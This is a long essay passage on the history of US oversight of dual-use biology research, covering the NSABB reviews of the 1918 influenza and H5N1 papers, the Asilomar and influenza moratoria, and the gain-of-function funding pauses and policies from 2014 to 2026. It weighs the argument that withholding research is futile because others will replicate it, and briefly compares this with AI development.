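In 2007 the NSABB proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research. It included a guide to deciding what to publish, *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, which starts from the presumption that scientists should share their results as fully as possible and that restrictions should be rare. Reviewers then consider whether the information is new, whether somebody could misuse it directly, and, if misuse would require other information or technology, whether that is already available. They also consider how much skill and equipment misuse would take, how soon it could happen, whether countermeasures exist, and what good the information could do and how soon.

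What is already available can make publishing a paper less dangerous or more dangerous. If the paper's contents are already public, publishing them again adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that posed by what the same people can already get. But if an attacker can already get everything except what the paper supplies, publishing it is more dangerous because it provides the missing piece. Anyone who argues that the technology is already out there therefore has to specify whether they mean the paper's contents or the other things an attacker would need.

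The board asked what was already available, which is much easier to check than what other laboratories will do. The lists contain no question about whether somebody else will soon reach the same result, or whether holding a paper back would slow them down, so reviewers who follow the guide do not have to forecast either.

The board also considered options between full publication and none. Reviewers could recommend removing details, limiting who receives them, or waiting until "a clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint" after which release would be less risky. The board thought that most journals could not limit distribution, but it suggested that researchers with an important early result might tell public health or security experts first, so that work on countermeasures could begin before everyone else heard. This is much like a defender-first window, which requires a channel for getting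 information only to defenders. Five years later, the United States still had no such channel.

### The 1918 influenza papers

The board had no framework when its first case arrived. In 2005 two groups of researchers submitted papers on the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Between them they had worked out the virus's complete gene sequence and rebuilt it. The board's members took office in June, and CDC's *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus* dates the start of work on the whole virus to August. The board reviewed the papers in September, and *Science* and *Nature* published them in the first week of October.

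The board unanimously endorsed publication so that other scientists could check the findings and use them to develop tests, treatments and preventive measures. The review may not have mattered much. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted on the review at the last minute, and that the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said he could and would have published regardless. American policy was to let scientists publish research unless the government had classified it. In another case that year, the health department asked a journal not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply with botulinum toxin, but the journal published it.

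Two senior officials, Fauci and Gerberding, defended the 1918 decision partly by arguing that others could replicate the work. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005), they wrote that the techniques were "already accessible to anyone with the will and means" to do similar experiments, and that trying to enforce a worldwide ban on research into such viruses would be "impossible and counterproductive".

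Neither point does much to justify publishing. The techniques may have been accessible, but the full sequence was new, and a laboratory without it would have had to recover it itself. Withholding two papers is also far less ambitious than banning research worldwide, and could be easy even if a ban were hopeless. Fauci and Gerberding's argument about the benefits was stronger. H5N1 bird flu had by then killed 60 people in Asia, and they expected the 1918 findings to help scientists recognise dangerous changes in it. They judged these benefits certain and the risks theoretical.

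Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, came to wish it had taken longer to decide. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes him as having "some regrets about that decision" because the board could have influenced policy. The board faced many of the same questions six years later, when it deliberated for more than five weeks before giving its first advice, with many more people watching.

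### The advice to redact the H5N1 papers

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Some scientists thought the true death rate was lower because mild cases go uncounted. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. In 2006 an expert panel advised NIH to fund experiments to find out. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

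NIH then funded two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to model how flu spreads between people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, a month before anyone on the board saw a manuscript.

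Eight members of the board received the two papers by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review. The whole board soon joined the review, exchanging hundreds of emails and spending more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the mutations, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. It was the first time the board had advised any restriction.

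The board members explained their reasoning in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that full publication would help "some person, organization, or government" make a similar virus and cause a pandemic the world was not prepared for. They thought publishing only the basic result would still warn everyone that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall had worried that redaction was a slippery slope, but the evidence persuaded him that the experiments were too easy to repeat and that the board should not "put a recipe out there". Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, stressed that nobody could take the information back once it was published.

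The virologist Vincent Racaniello objected that scientists publish papers so that others can duplicate and extend the findings. He told the science writer Carl Zimmer that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments. This is a serious problem for any system of approved recipients, because nobody can list in advance everyone who will need the information. The editors of *Science* supported the board's aim but worried about flu researchers who needed the details to protect the public. They said their response would depend heavily on whether the government wrote a plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked.

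### Why nobody could make redaction work

The government accepted the advice in December and started looking for a way to share the details securely. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the two papers. They read both the full and the redacted versions and agreed that redacting them was "not viable". They could not see how to get the details to laboratories around the world and still keep them confidential. Public health agencies wanted the data soon, and somebody would have had to decide who qualified for access, who would run the system and who would be liable if the details leaked. Some participants added that redaction would achieve little, since the researchers had used well-known methods and knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing.

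The WHO study group preferred full publication, after a pause to explain the work to the public and review its safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that Keim and Fauci did not support this. The participants were mostly flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, pointed out that a group with so many scientists was likely to oppose restrictions on research, and that WHO had a fragile virus-sharing agreement to protect. The consensus is therefore better evidence about the practical obstacles, on which Keim and Fauci agreed with the others, than about whether publication was worth the risk.

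The virus-sharing agreement mattered because flu surveillance depends on countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 was circulating, sending samples abroad. Governments had reached the agreement only in 2011, after years of negotiation. It commits countries to share viruses and recipients to share the benefits. Officials in affected countries were likely to see redaction as withholding and might have stopped sending samples. Restricting publication could then have left defenders knowing less about the natural virus, whether or not it hindered attackers.

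When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, the NIH director, Francis Collins, said that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) that the board had found that it "couldn't make redaction work". He said there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

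The government had not built the means to provide controlled access, the only form of restriction the board had wanted, so in March the board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. A member could vote for publication and still believe that the November advice had been right, and Keim and several others said afterwards that controlled access would have been the better option. The reversal therefore does not show that the board had come to think restriction was pointless.

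### The vote in March

The board also had new information. Both teams had revised their papers, security officials gave a classified briefing, and Fouchier answered questions, reportedly for two hours. He explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, which some members had not understood in November. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, which described a hybrid virus made with a milder strain. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

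NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers would not let anyone cause serious harm in the near term, because neither virus seemed to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. They warned that information that would let someone make such a virus should stay out of Fouchier's paper. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and other animals, assess their risk and choose strains for vaccines. And they feared that withholding the data would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

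The minority read the same data differently. They thought that Fouchier's virus could spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, which made his paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that defenders could use the information soon. Natural viruses might evolve by other routes, so watching for these mutations could distract people from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread. The minority accepted that publication might bring benefits, but thought it unlikely that anyone would fully realise them soon.

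The disagreement was thus largely about two factual questions, how dangerous one virus was and how quickly health agencies could use a list of mutations. The first was hard to settle because, as the WHO group noted, neither team had designed its experiments to measure how deadly or transmissible its virus was. Keim said even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about this uncertainty. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against, said he had seen no new data suggesting that Fouchier's virus was less virulent than its parent, and had had too little time to assess some of what the board heard.

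Osterholm complained in a letter that the presentations had been one-sided and designed to favour full publication, but the board's director at NIH disputed this. NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the board, and funded the research of some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". These ties don't show that the majority was wrong, but they make its vote weaker evidence than a vote by a board independent of the funder.

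The government accepted the board's advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) gave much the same reasons as the majority and noted that the Dutch government was reviewing Fouchier's work under its own laws. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Where copying entered the reasoning

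Copying was central to the board's discussions. In November 2011, the board treated easy copying as a reason to withhold the papers, and seldom as a reason to think that withholding them would be futile. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, a retired judge's account of her time on the board, says that much of the discussion was about how readily others could replicate the research, who could do it, and what facilities they would need. The commentary *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) describes the purpose of the original advice as "to prevent others from replicating their work".

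People in Geneva used almost the same fact to argue for publication. They said the methods were well known, so withholding them would achieve nothing. Fauci and Gerberding had reasoned similarly about the 1918 virus.

Both inferences can be sound, because they apply to different situations. Withholding a paper helps when the experiment is easy to repeat with the paper but hard without it, and does little when the experiment is about equally easy either way. Casadevall called the work easy to repeat and the paper a recipe, which suggests he had the first situation in mind. The WHO participants who thought experts could fill in the gaps were claiming the second.

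The WHO report does not describe any test of that claim. The organisers could have given a redacted paper to a capable laboratory that had not seen the original and asked its staff to write down what was missing. Even if they had succeeded, redaction might still have stopped people with less training. But it could not have hidden the most useful clue for any expert who wanted to repeat the work, which was that it could be done. Fouchier had already announced that in Malta, and the board wanted everyone to know it.

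According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was also concerned, though less so at first, that well-meaning scientists might cause laboratory accidents when they tried to repeat the experiments. The risk of an accident grows with every laboratory that does the work. If each had a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year (an invented figure), ten independent laboratories would pose a risk of almost 10%. Even if a few laboratories were certain to repeat the experiments, it would still be worth discouraging the rest. The replication argument is weak against this concern because it depends on the assumption that nothing is left to protect once a second laboratory has the capability.

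In March 2012, the board expected that the two teams and "other laboratories around the world" would consider doing more experiments of this type. It did not include this forecast among its reasons for publishing the papers, although the replication argument would imply that there was no point in holding them back. Instead, the board treated the prospect of replication as a reason for more oversight, starting earlier. It concluded that scientists and funders needed guidelines, because nothing existed to help them weigh the risks and benefits of such flu experiments before doing or publishing them.

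The American policy that came out during the March meeting covered only research that the federal government conducted or paid for. Ronald Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential 2004 report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that the United States could classify its own research but "can't classify foreign research". He concluded that mandatory controls would not work in a global enterprise and that scientists everywhere would have to restrain themselves voluntarily. But one determined group can refuse to do so, as in the unilateralist's curse. Foreign laws were not always weaker than American ones, though. The Dutch government invoked European export controls over Fouchier's paper before the board's second review.

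In November 2012 the board set out more exactly when H5N1 research might need something other than open publication. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) gives four signs:

- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
- The harm could come in the near term.
- Countermeasures are missing, inadequate or vulnerable.
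- Misuse would take little or no further information, and the necessary skills, technology and materials are readily accessible.

The last of these almost reverses the replication argument, because the board's case for withholding the one thing people still lack grows stronger as the skills and materials spread. The board added that reviewers should consider the rapid spread of technology. It did not say what to do if another laboratory was about to publish the same result, when withholding would be least useful.

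The board said that a study might justify restriction without showing all four signs, and that a large enough danger could outweigh doubts about how soon or how easily anyone could misuse the work. It described the 12-to-6 vote as a reminder that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

### Whether nature would do it anyway

People who defended the H5N1 experiments often said that nature might produce the same virus, and there was some evidence for this. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same strain. Zimmer argued that because the viruses had evolved quickly in the laboratory, people should take seriously the possibility that the same could happen in nature. The WHO group agreed that it could happen but said the studies gave no estimate of how likely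 it was.

This sounds like the replication argument, with nature in place of other researchers. Unlike them, nature cannot be slowed by restricting scientists or sped up by publishing results. A natural pandemic also would not take the place of an artificial one, so the chance of a virus emerging from a laboratory or a terrorist group adds to the chance of it emerging from birds.

The better version of the argument is that research helps people prepare for the natural virus. The value of that preparation depends on how likely a natural pandemic is. Suppose, with invented figures, that H5N1 has a 1% chance each year of starting one, and that publishing the research would improve surveillance enough to prevent one in ten. Publication then removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it adds only 0.05 points through misuse and accidents. But if the natural chance is only 0.1%,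 publication removes 0.01 points and does more harm than good.

Keim accepted that bioterrorism with the modified virus was improbable, but he rejected the idea that an attacker would only be doing what nature was about to do. In *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Swazo (2013) quotes him as warning that a terrorist could introduce "a new evolutionary seed" that did not seem to exist in nature. That seed might not cause a pandemic at once, but it could set the virus on a new path towards one.

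Racaniello also doubted that the laboratory had reproduced what nature would do, but he drew the opposite conclusion about the danger. He argued that results in ferrets may not predict what happens in people, and that passing a virus through ferrets might even make it milder in humans. If he was right, the papers were less dangerous than the board feared, but also less useful for spotting the next pandemic strain, at least until further experiments showed what controls transmission. Racaniello wanted the papers published so that other virologists could do those experiments. It is hard to argue both that the mutations would help identify dangerous strains in nature and that they would be no use to an attacker.

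American officials later turned the argument into a rule. From 2013 the health department would fund experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals only if the resulting virus "could be produced through a natural evolutionary process". Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the framework's seven conditions. If a virus would almost certainly never arise naturally, preparing for it has little benefit, and the only likely source of an outbreak is the research itself. Epstein notes that the government's 2024 policy omits the condition, although it still requires the benefits to justify the risk. A funder who applies the condition has to show that the virus could evolve naturally, but people who use the argument informally seldom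 try to show this.

Dangerous AI models do not evolve in nature as viruses do, so only a person or an organisation could build one. Developers can still say that they are preparing for what a rival will build, but a rival, unlike a virus, may respond to what they do and can sign an agreement.

### What the delays were for

The 1918 papers were hardly delayed. The H5N1 papers appeared between five and seven months after the board first advised against publishing them in full. In that time, the researchers clarified their results and explained their safety measures, and WHO held its consultation. The government tried to set up controlled access and issued its new policy on dual-use research. Researchers also paused some experiments. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, said one of the main reasons for the pauses was to let scientists explain the nature and importance of the work to the public.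 Sandman worried that scientists would try to educate people out of their concerns instead of discussing how much risk was acceptable.

Most of this work made the decision better informed but did little to protect anyone from the virus. In November 2012, after both papers had come out, the board still described the available countermeasures as inadequate for a widespread H5N1 emergency. In the same report, it said that it may be right to delay a finding until countermeasures have been developed or tested and are widely available. The majority had not applied that condition in March because they thought misuse was not a near-term danger. The delay arguably gave defenders little, but nobody had asked them to finish anything before publication, so the case does not show that they couldn't have used the time.

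A 2013 discovery led to the kind of delay that the 2007 guide describes. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from an infant with botulism. They published the discovery but withheld the toxin's gene sequence, because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Other laboratories then tested the toxin, and by 2015 government scientists had reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence was also public by then.

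The California researchers could have made a good replication argument, since the toxin came from a natural bacterium that another hospital might have found in another patient. They withheld the sequence anyway. The delay made it hard for other scientists to check whether the toxin was new, and it turned out to be a hybrid of known types. Still, the researchers had said what work they were waiting for, and a few laboratories could do it.

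The horsepox paper had no such endpoint. David Evans, the virologist who led the synthesis, told a WHO committee about it in November 2016, fourteen months before the paper appeared. The publisher's committee weighed the risks and benefits of the paper as it stood, and did not make publication wait until governments had built up their reserves of smallpox vaccine. Such a condition would have been hard to set. A laboratory can test an antitoxin, but many governments would have had to pay for larger vaccine reserves, and somebody would have had to decide how much was enough, so a journal might have waited indefinitely.

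## How funding limits and moratoria on dangerous biology were argued

Researchers had already made the virus by the time a journal received the horsepox paper. The NSABB had the same problem with H5N1. It could advise on who should read about the modified viruses, but two laboratories had already made them. A limit on funding the work, or on doing it at all, applies before the experiment. If the limit holds, there is no virus to escape and no method to leak, and other groups do not learn that the experiment can succeed.

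Acting early means judging an experiment before anyone knows its result. Some researchers objected to American rules on work "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen, arguing that nobody would need to do the research if its result were predictable. Epstein, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, replies that it makes no sense to finish a project in order to learn whether it should have started. He is right that reviewers have to forecast, but their forecasts will sometimes be wrong, so any such rule will stop some harmless projects and allow some dangerous ones.

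A government can usually stop paying for research without passing a new law, but this affects only the people it pays. Epstein points out that the American executive branch cannot control research that private organisations fund and carry out unless Congress has given it the authority. It has even less control over research that foreign governments fund. American funding limits did not cover the horsepox synthesis, which a company paid for and a Canadian laboratory carried out.

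Private funders can set their own limits. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, adopted a procedure in 2005 for reviewing grant applications for research that someone might misuse. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that by the end of 2006 the trust had picked out three proposals for extra scrutiny and judged none of them a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more and rejected both for weak science, not for security reasons. Rappert argues that the low numbers partly reflect how reviewers look for danger and weigh it, though dangerous proposals may also be rare.

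A funding ban with gaps can still be worth having against accidents. To use invented figures, suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, for a combined risk of 9.6%, and the government funds eight of them. If a funding ban closes those eight, the risk falls to 2%. If one of the eight then finds other money and moves somewhere with twice the accident rate, the risk rises to 4%. If four do so, it returns to 9.6%, the same as without the ban. Such a ban is less useful against the spread of knowledge, because one laboratory outside it can publish the method for everybody.

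### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. Both used recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. The first kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and the signatories feared that altered bacteria might spread among people. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

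About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards that became stricter as the estimated risk rose, and that a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should still wait. The safeguards included host bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. NIH issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. It updated them for almost fifty years, until its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards.

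Because others might go ahead, the signatories asked them to stop too. This was more realistic than it would be for most technologies, because few laboratories had mastered recombinant DNA, two of the technique's inventors had signed the letter, and most of the people who could use it depended on public grants. There was hardly any industry to object, since Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, started only in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

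The general pause lasted about seven months and produced a scale of containment and a plan for safer bacteria. Engineering the first approved strain took more than another year, so researchers whose experiments required it waited much longer. This is a rare case in which scientists stopped, built a specific protection and then carried on. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the fears exaggerated, but even if he was right, the pause did little harm.

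Asilomar is a weaker precedent for restricting deliberate misuse, which the organisers kept off the agenda. No biologist wants to release a dangerous bacterium by mistake, so each had a reason to hold back if the others did. A state or terrorist group that wants a weapon would not have attended and does not have that reason to hold back.

### The influenza researchers' moratorium

In January 2012, while the advice to redact the H5N1 papers was still in force, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other scientists agreed to a 60-day moratorium. They would not do research that made highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. According to Epstein, they defended the work as safe and important, but accepted that it had caused "intense public debate" and wanted time to find solutions.

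The pledge had an end date but no clear condition for resuming work. The researchers extended it by almost eight months, after which three leading researchers called for work to resume, saying that the conditions "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. The original signatories and one more declared the moratorium over in January 2013, a year after it began, without waiting for the slowest government. NIH published its own conditions for funding such work a month later, so scientists elsewhere could restart while those who depended on NIH were still waiting.

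Unlike a national funding limit, an agreement among researchers can cross borders, but it lasts only as long as they want it to. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) reports that Fouchier declared he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his studies with money from the European Union. The paper adds that his department had since 1997 been considering research on how bird flu spreads, so its interest predated the American grant.

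This supports the claim that a determined scientist can find another funder, but it is poor evidence that an unconnected group would have done the same work, because Fouchier had already made his virus with American money. If NIH had refused the original proposal, the European Union would have been deciding whether to fund an untested idea.

The year of the moratorium led to two sets of American rules. The first, from March 2012, required extra review of experiments that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins with any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Epstein notes that this policy would have covered the H5N1 proposals but held them to no higher standard than research that could never start a pandemic. The NIH conditions of February 2013 set a higher standard. Officials above the funding agency had to review each proposal, and their refusal was final.

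None of the seven conditions in the 2013 rules concerned whether somebody else was likely to do the experiment, so researchers could not win approval by pointing to a laboratory abroad that was about to make the same virus. They had to show that the question was important to public health and that they had no safer way to answer it. The health department could still respond to events abroad in other ways, and in August 2013 it extended the rules to another bird flu, H7N9, after people in China died of it.

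Protection against the viruses themselves improved little during the year. The board still considered the countermeasures inadequate in November 2012, and the moratorium's signatories had not made better ones a condition for restarting the research.

### The funding pause of 2014

The next pause followed accidents that did not involve enhanced viruses. In 2014, American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a culture of a mild flu virus with H5N1. If the country's best laboratories made such mistakes with ordinary samples, they might also make them with a virus engineered to spread.

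Scientists disagreed publicly about what to do. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ones. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. It added that research often has unexpected results, which makes the risks and benefits hard to assess. This is a fair point about the benefits, but it also applies to the risks.

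On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a funding pause, and NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) set out its terms. The government would give no new or continuing money to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. NIH staff could help researchers change their plans to avoid the experiments it covered.

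The pause was to last until a broad review produced a new policy. It covered every federal agency, although only the health department had paid for the H5N1 work. Epstein explains that this removed any impression that another agency might fund what the health department could not. The government had foreseen that work might move between its own departments and prevented this with a single rule. Beyond that, it could only encourage researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

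The pause had some effect abroad, however, because the United States paid for research there. It put on hold approved proposals by Fouchier, in the Netherlands, for work on H5 and H7 flu. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, argued that the moratorium should also cover privately funded experiments. Someone making the replication argument would instead have cited such work outside the federal system as a reason to give up on the moratorium.

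The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes Francis Collins, then the NIH director, as describing the other 11 as "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended. It is unclear from his remark whether other laboratories had answered the questions in the meantime, which would support the replication argument, or the questions had stopped being interesting, which would mean the research was less urgent than its defenders thought.

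Researchers also changed their experiments during the pause. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Kawaoka said his team had spent the pause using a system without live virus to identify mutations that help a bird flu enzyme work in mammalian cells. Once the pause ended, they would propose testing how those mutations affected the growth of real viruses. The safer method could therefore replace only part of the work, and its results made the live-virus experiments easier to design.

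The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years. During the pause, it commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and an ethics paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*, and the National Academies held two international symposia. The result was a procedure for reviewing proposals. Ending the pause required only a policy, so it would be unfair to fault the scientists for not producing a vaccine or a safer kind of laboratory. But if a delay is to be justified by the defences it allows, somebody has to be made responsible for building them, and the governmentிgave nobody that responsibility.

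People still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth doing. Samuel Stanley, the chairman of the NSABB, defended them, saying that "nature is the ultimate bioterrorist" and that evolution would produce enhanced strains anyway. Lipsitch answered that the work had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic.

### The board's report and the rules of 2017

In May 2016, the NSABB recommended special review, before funding, for gain-of-function experiments likely to create a pathogen that was probably both highly virulent and highly transmissible, able to spread uncontrollably among people. This standard was based on an experiment's likely result. Earlier rules were based on lists of named viruses, so a researcher could avoid them by starting from an unlisted one. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board also advised lifting the pause once the special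 review was in place.

The board wanted reviewers to apply eight principles. It kept the 2013 condition that the pathogen could arise naturally, but asked for scientific evidence that it could. It also added a requirement that the potential benefits justify the risks. As in 2013, none of the principles covered what other laboratories might do. The board addressed those laboratories separately by asking the government to consider overseeing the riskiest research in the United States, regardless of who funded it, and to discuss the problem with other countries.

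The White House turned the advice into guidance in January 2017, and the health department issued its own version in December. The guidance replaced the principle that a pathogen must be able to arise naturally with a requirement that it be a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic". Epstein explains that officials recognised a future pandemic might not come from nature. A researcher could therefore make a form of the replication argument, that a virus was worth making because a hostile group was likely to make it. Reviewers would still need more than speculation, and they would also have to consider whether making the virus first would help the hostile group by proving that it could be done.

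The White House addressed privately funded research only by writing that the government should consider ways to oversee "all relevant research activities". Critics found the rules too loose for dangerous work that remained eligible for grants. Inglesby told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the new system working before the moratorium ended. He also objected to the system's exemption for disease surveillance, because a researcher's purpose does not change how dangerous a new virus is. Lipsitch noticed a problem with requiring researchers to show that there was no safer way to answer their question. Only a dangerous experiment can reveal with certainty whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, so a researcher who asks that question will always meet the requirement.

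In seven years, the health department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two after changes, funded only the less dangerous part of the third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein writes that this surprised the people who had designed the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either these respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

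The low count also makes it unlikely that the reviews themselves drove much research abroad, although some scientists may have avoided them by never applying, and the count would not include those scientists. The rules did burden some researchers. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, described colleagues whose work had been in limbo and who had spent much of their time justifying it.

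### The policy of 2024

The COVID-19 pandemic drew attention to research that the United States had funded abroad. NIH had supported work in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice. NIH has said the viruses in this project were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source. Epstein writes that no definitive evidence shows whether the pandemic started in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

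NIH had decided that the Wuhan project fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 rules, but it attached a condition to the funding. If any of the combined viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, the laboratory had to stop the work and report to NIH. A funder who pays for work abroad can therefore set limits there that its government could not impose by law. Such a condition depends on the laboratory's reporting and ends with the grant.

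In 2022 Congress told the White House to write a policy for overseeing research on enhanced pathogens. Congress could have included privately funded research, but limited the law to federally funded work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked to review the rules again, recommended in 2023 that federally funded work at foreign institutions receive oversight equivalent to that in the United States. It also wanted to widen the definition of covered pathogens to include moderately transmissible and moderately virulent ones, since COVID-19 had devastated the world despite killing a relatively small share of the people it infected.

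The resulting policy, published in May 2024, combined the separate rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. It ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work but still covered only government-funded research. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* news story reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes the new rules as broader than the old ones but narrower than a proposal from the year before. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in the *New York Times*. He found it clearer than before but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

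The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

### The order of 2025 and what followed

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy, due within 120 days, was ready. It also directed them to stop funding such research in countries of concern, such as China, and anywhere else without adequate oversight.

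Trump's reasoning about other countries was almost the opposite of the replication argument. People who make that argument warn that American restrictions will send dangerous work abroad. In his order, Trump blamed American funding for sending it there, and warned that this could lead to more research on pathogens "in settings without adequate safeguards". Both could be true of different laboratories. Ending American grants may end the research at a foreign laboratory that depends on them. But if the laboratory's own government would pay instead, the research would continue and the United States would lose grant conditions like the one in Wuhan. Officials would need to know which laboratories had other funders, and the order does not require them to find out.

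The order also gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal funding, and to propose any law they needed. Recipients of federal grants would have to certify that they did not take part in or pay for dangerous work abroad that broke the new rules.

The suspension covered a wide range of research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story, reports that NIH halted 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists do not usually think the tuberculosis bacterium could cause an explosive epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure the disease. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. An NIH official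 flagged 172 further awards of all kinds for possible suspension.

In a July 2025 letter, ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, complained that the suspensions included standard tuberculosis experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years, and that the disruption was undermining American leadership in science. The first complaint is stronger, because halting tuberculosis research delays treatments no matter which country leads. Losing the lead matters to national prestige and perhaps to security, but it increases the danger only if the new leader is less careful.

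By September 2025 the White House had missed its deadline for the new policy (Reason, 2025). The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. One of the seven is recreating an extinct pathogen, so the government could no longer pay for a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus like the one the NSABB endorsed in 2005. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift in focus from a list of pathogens to the consequences of the research.

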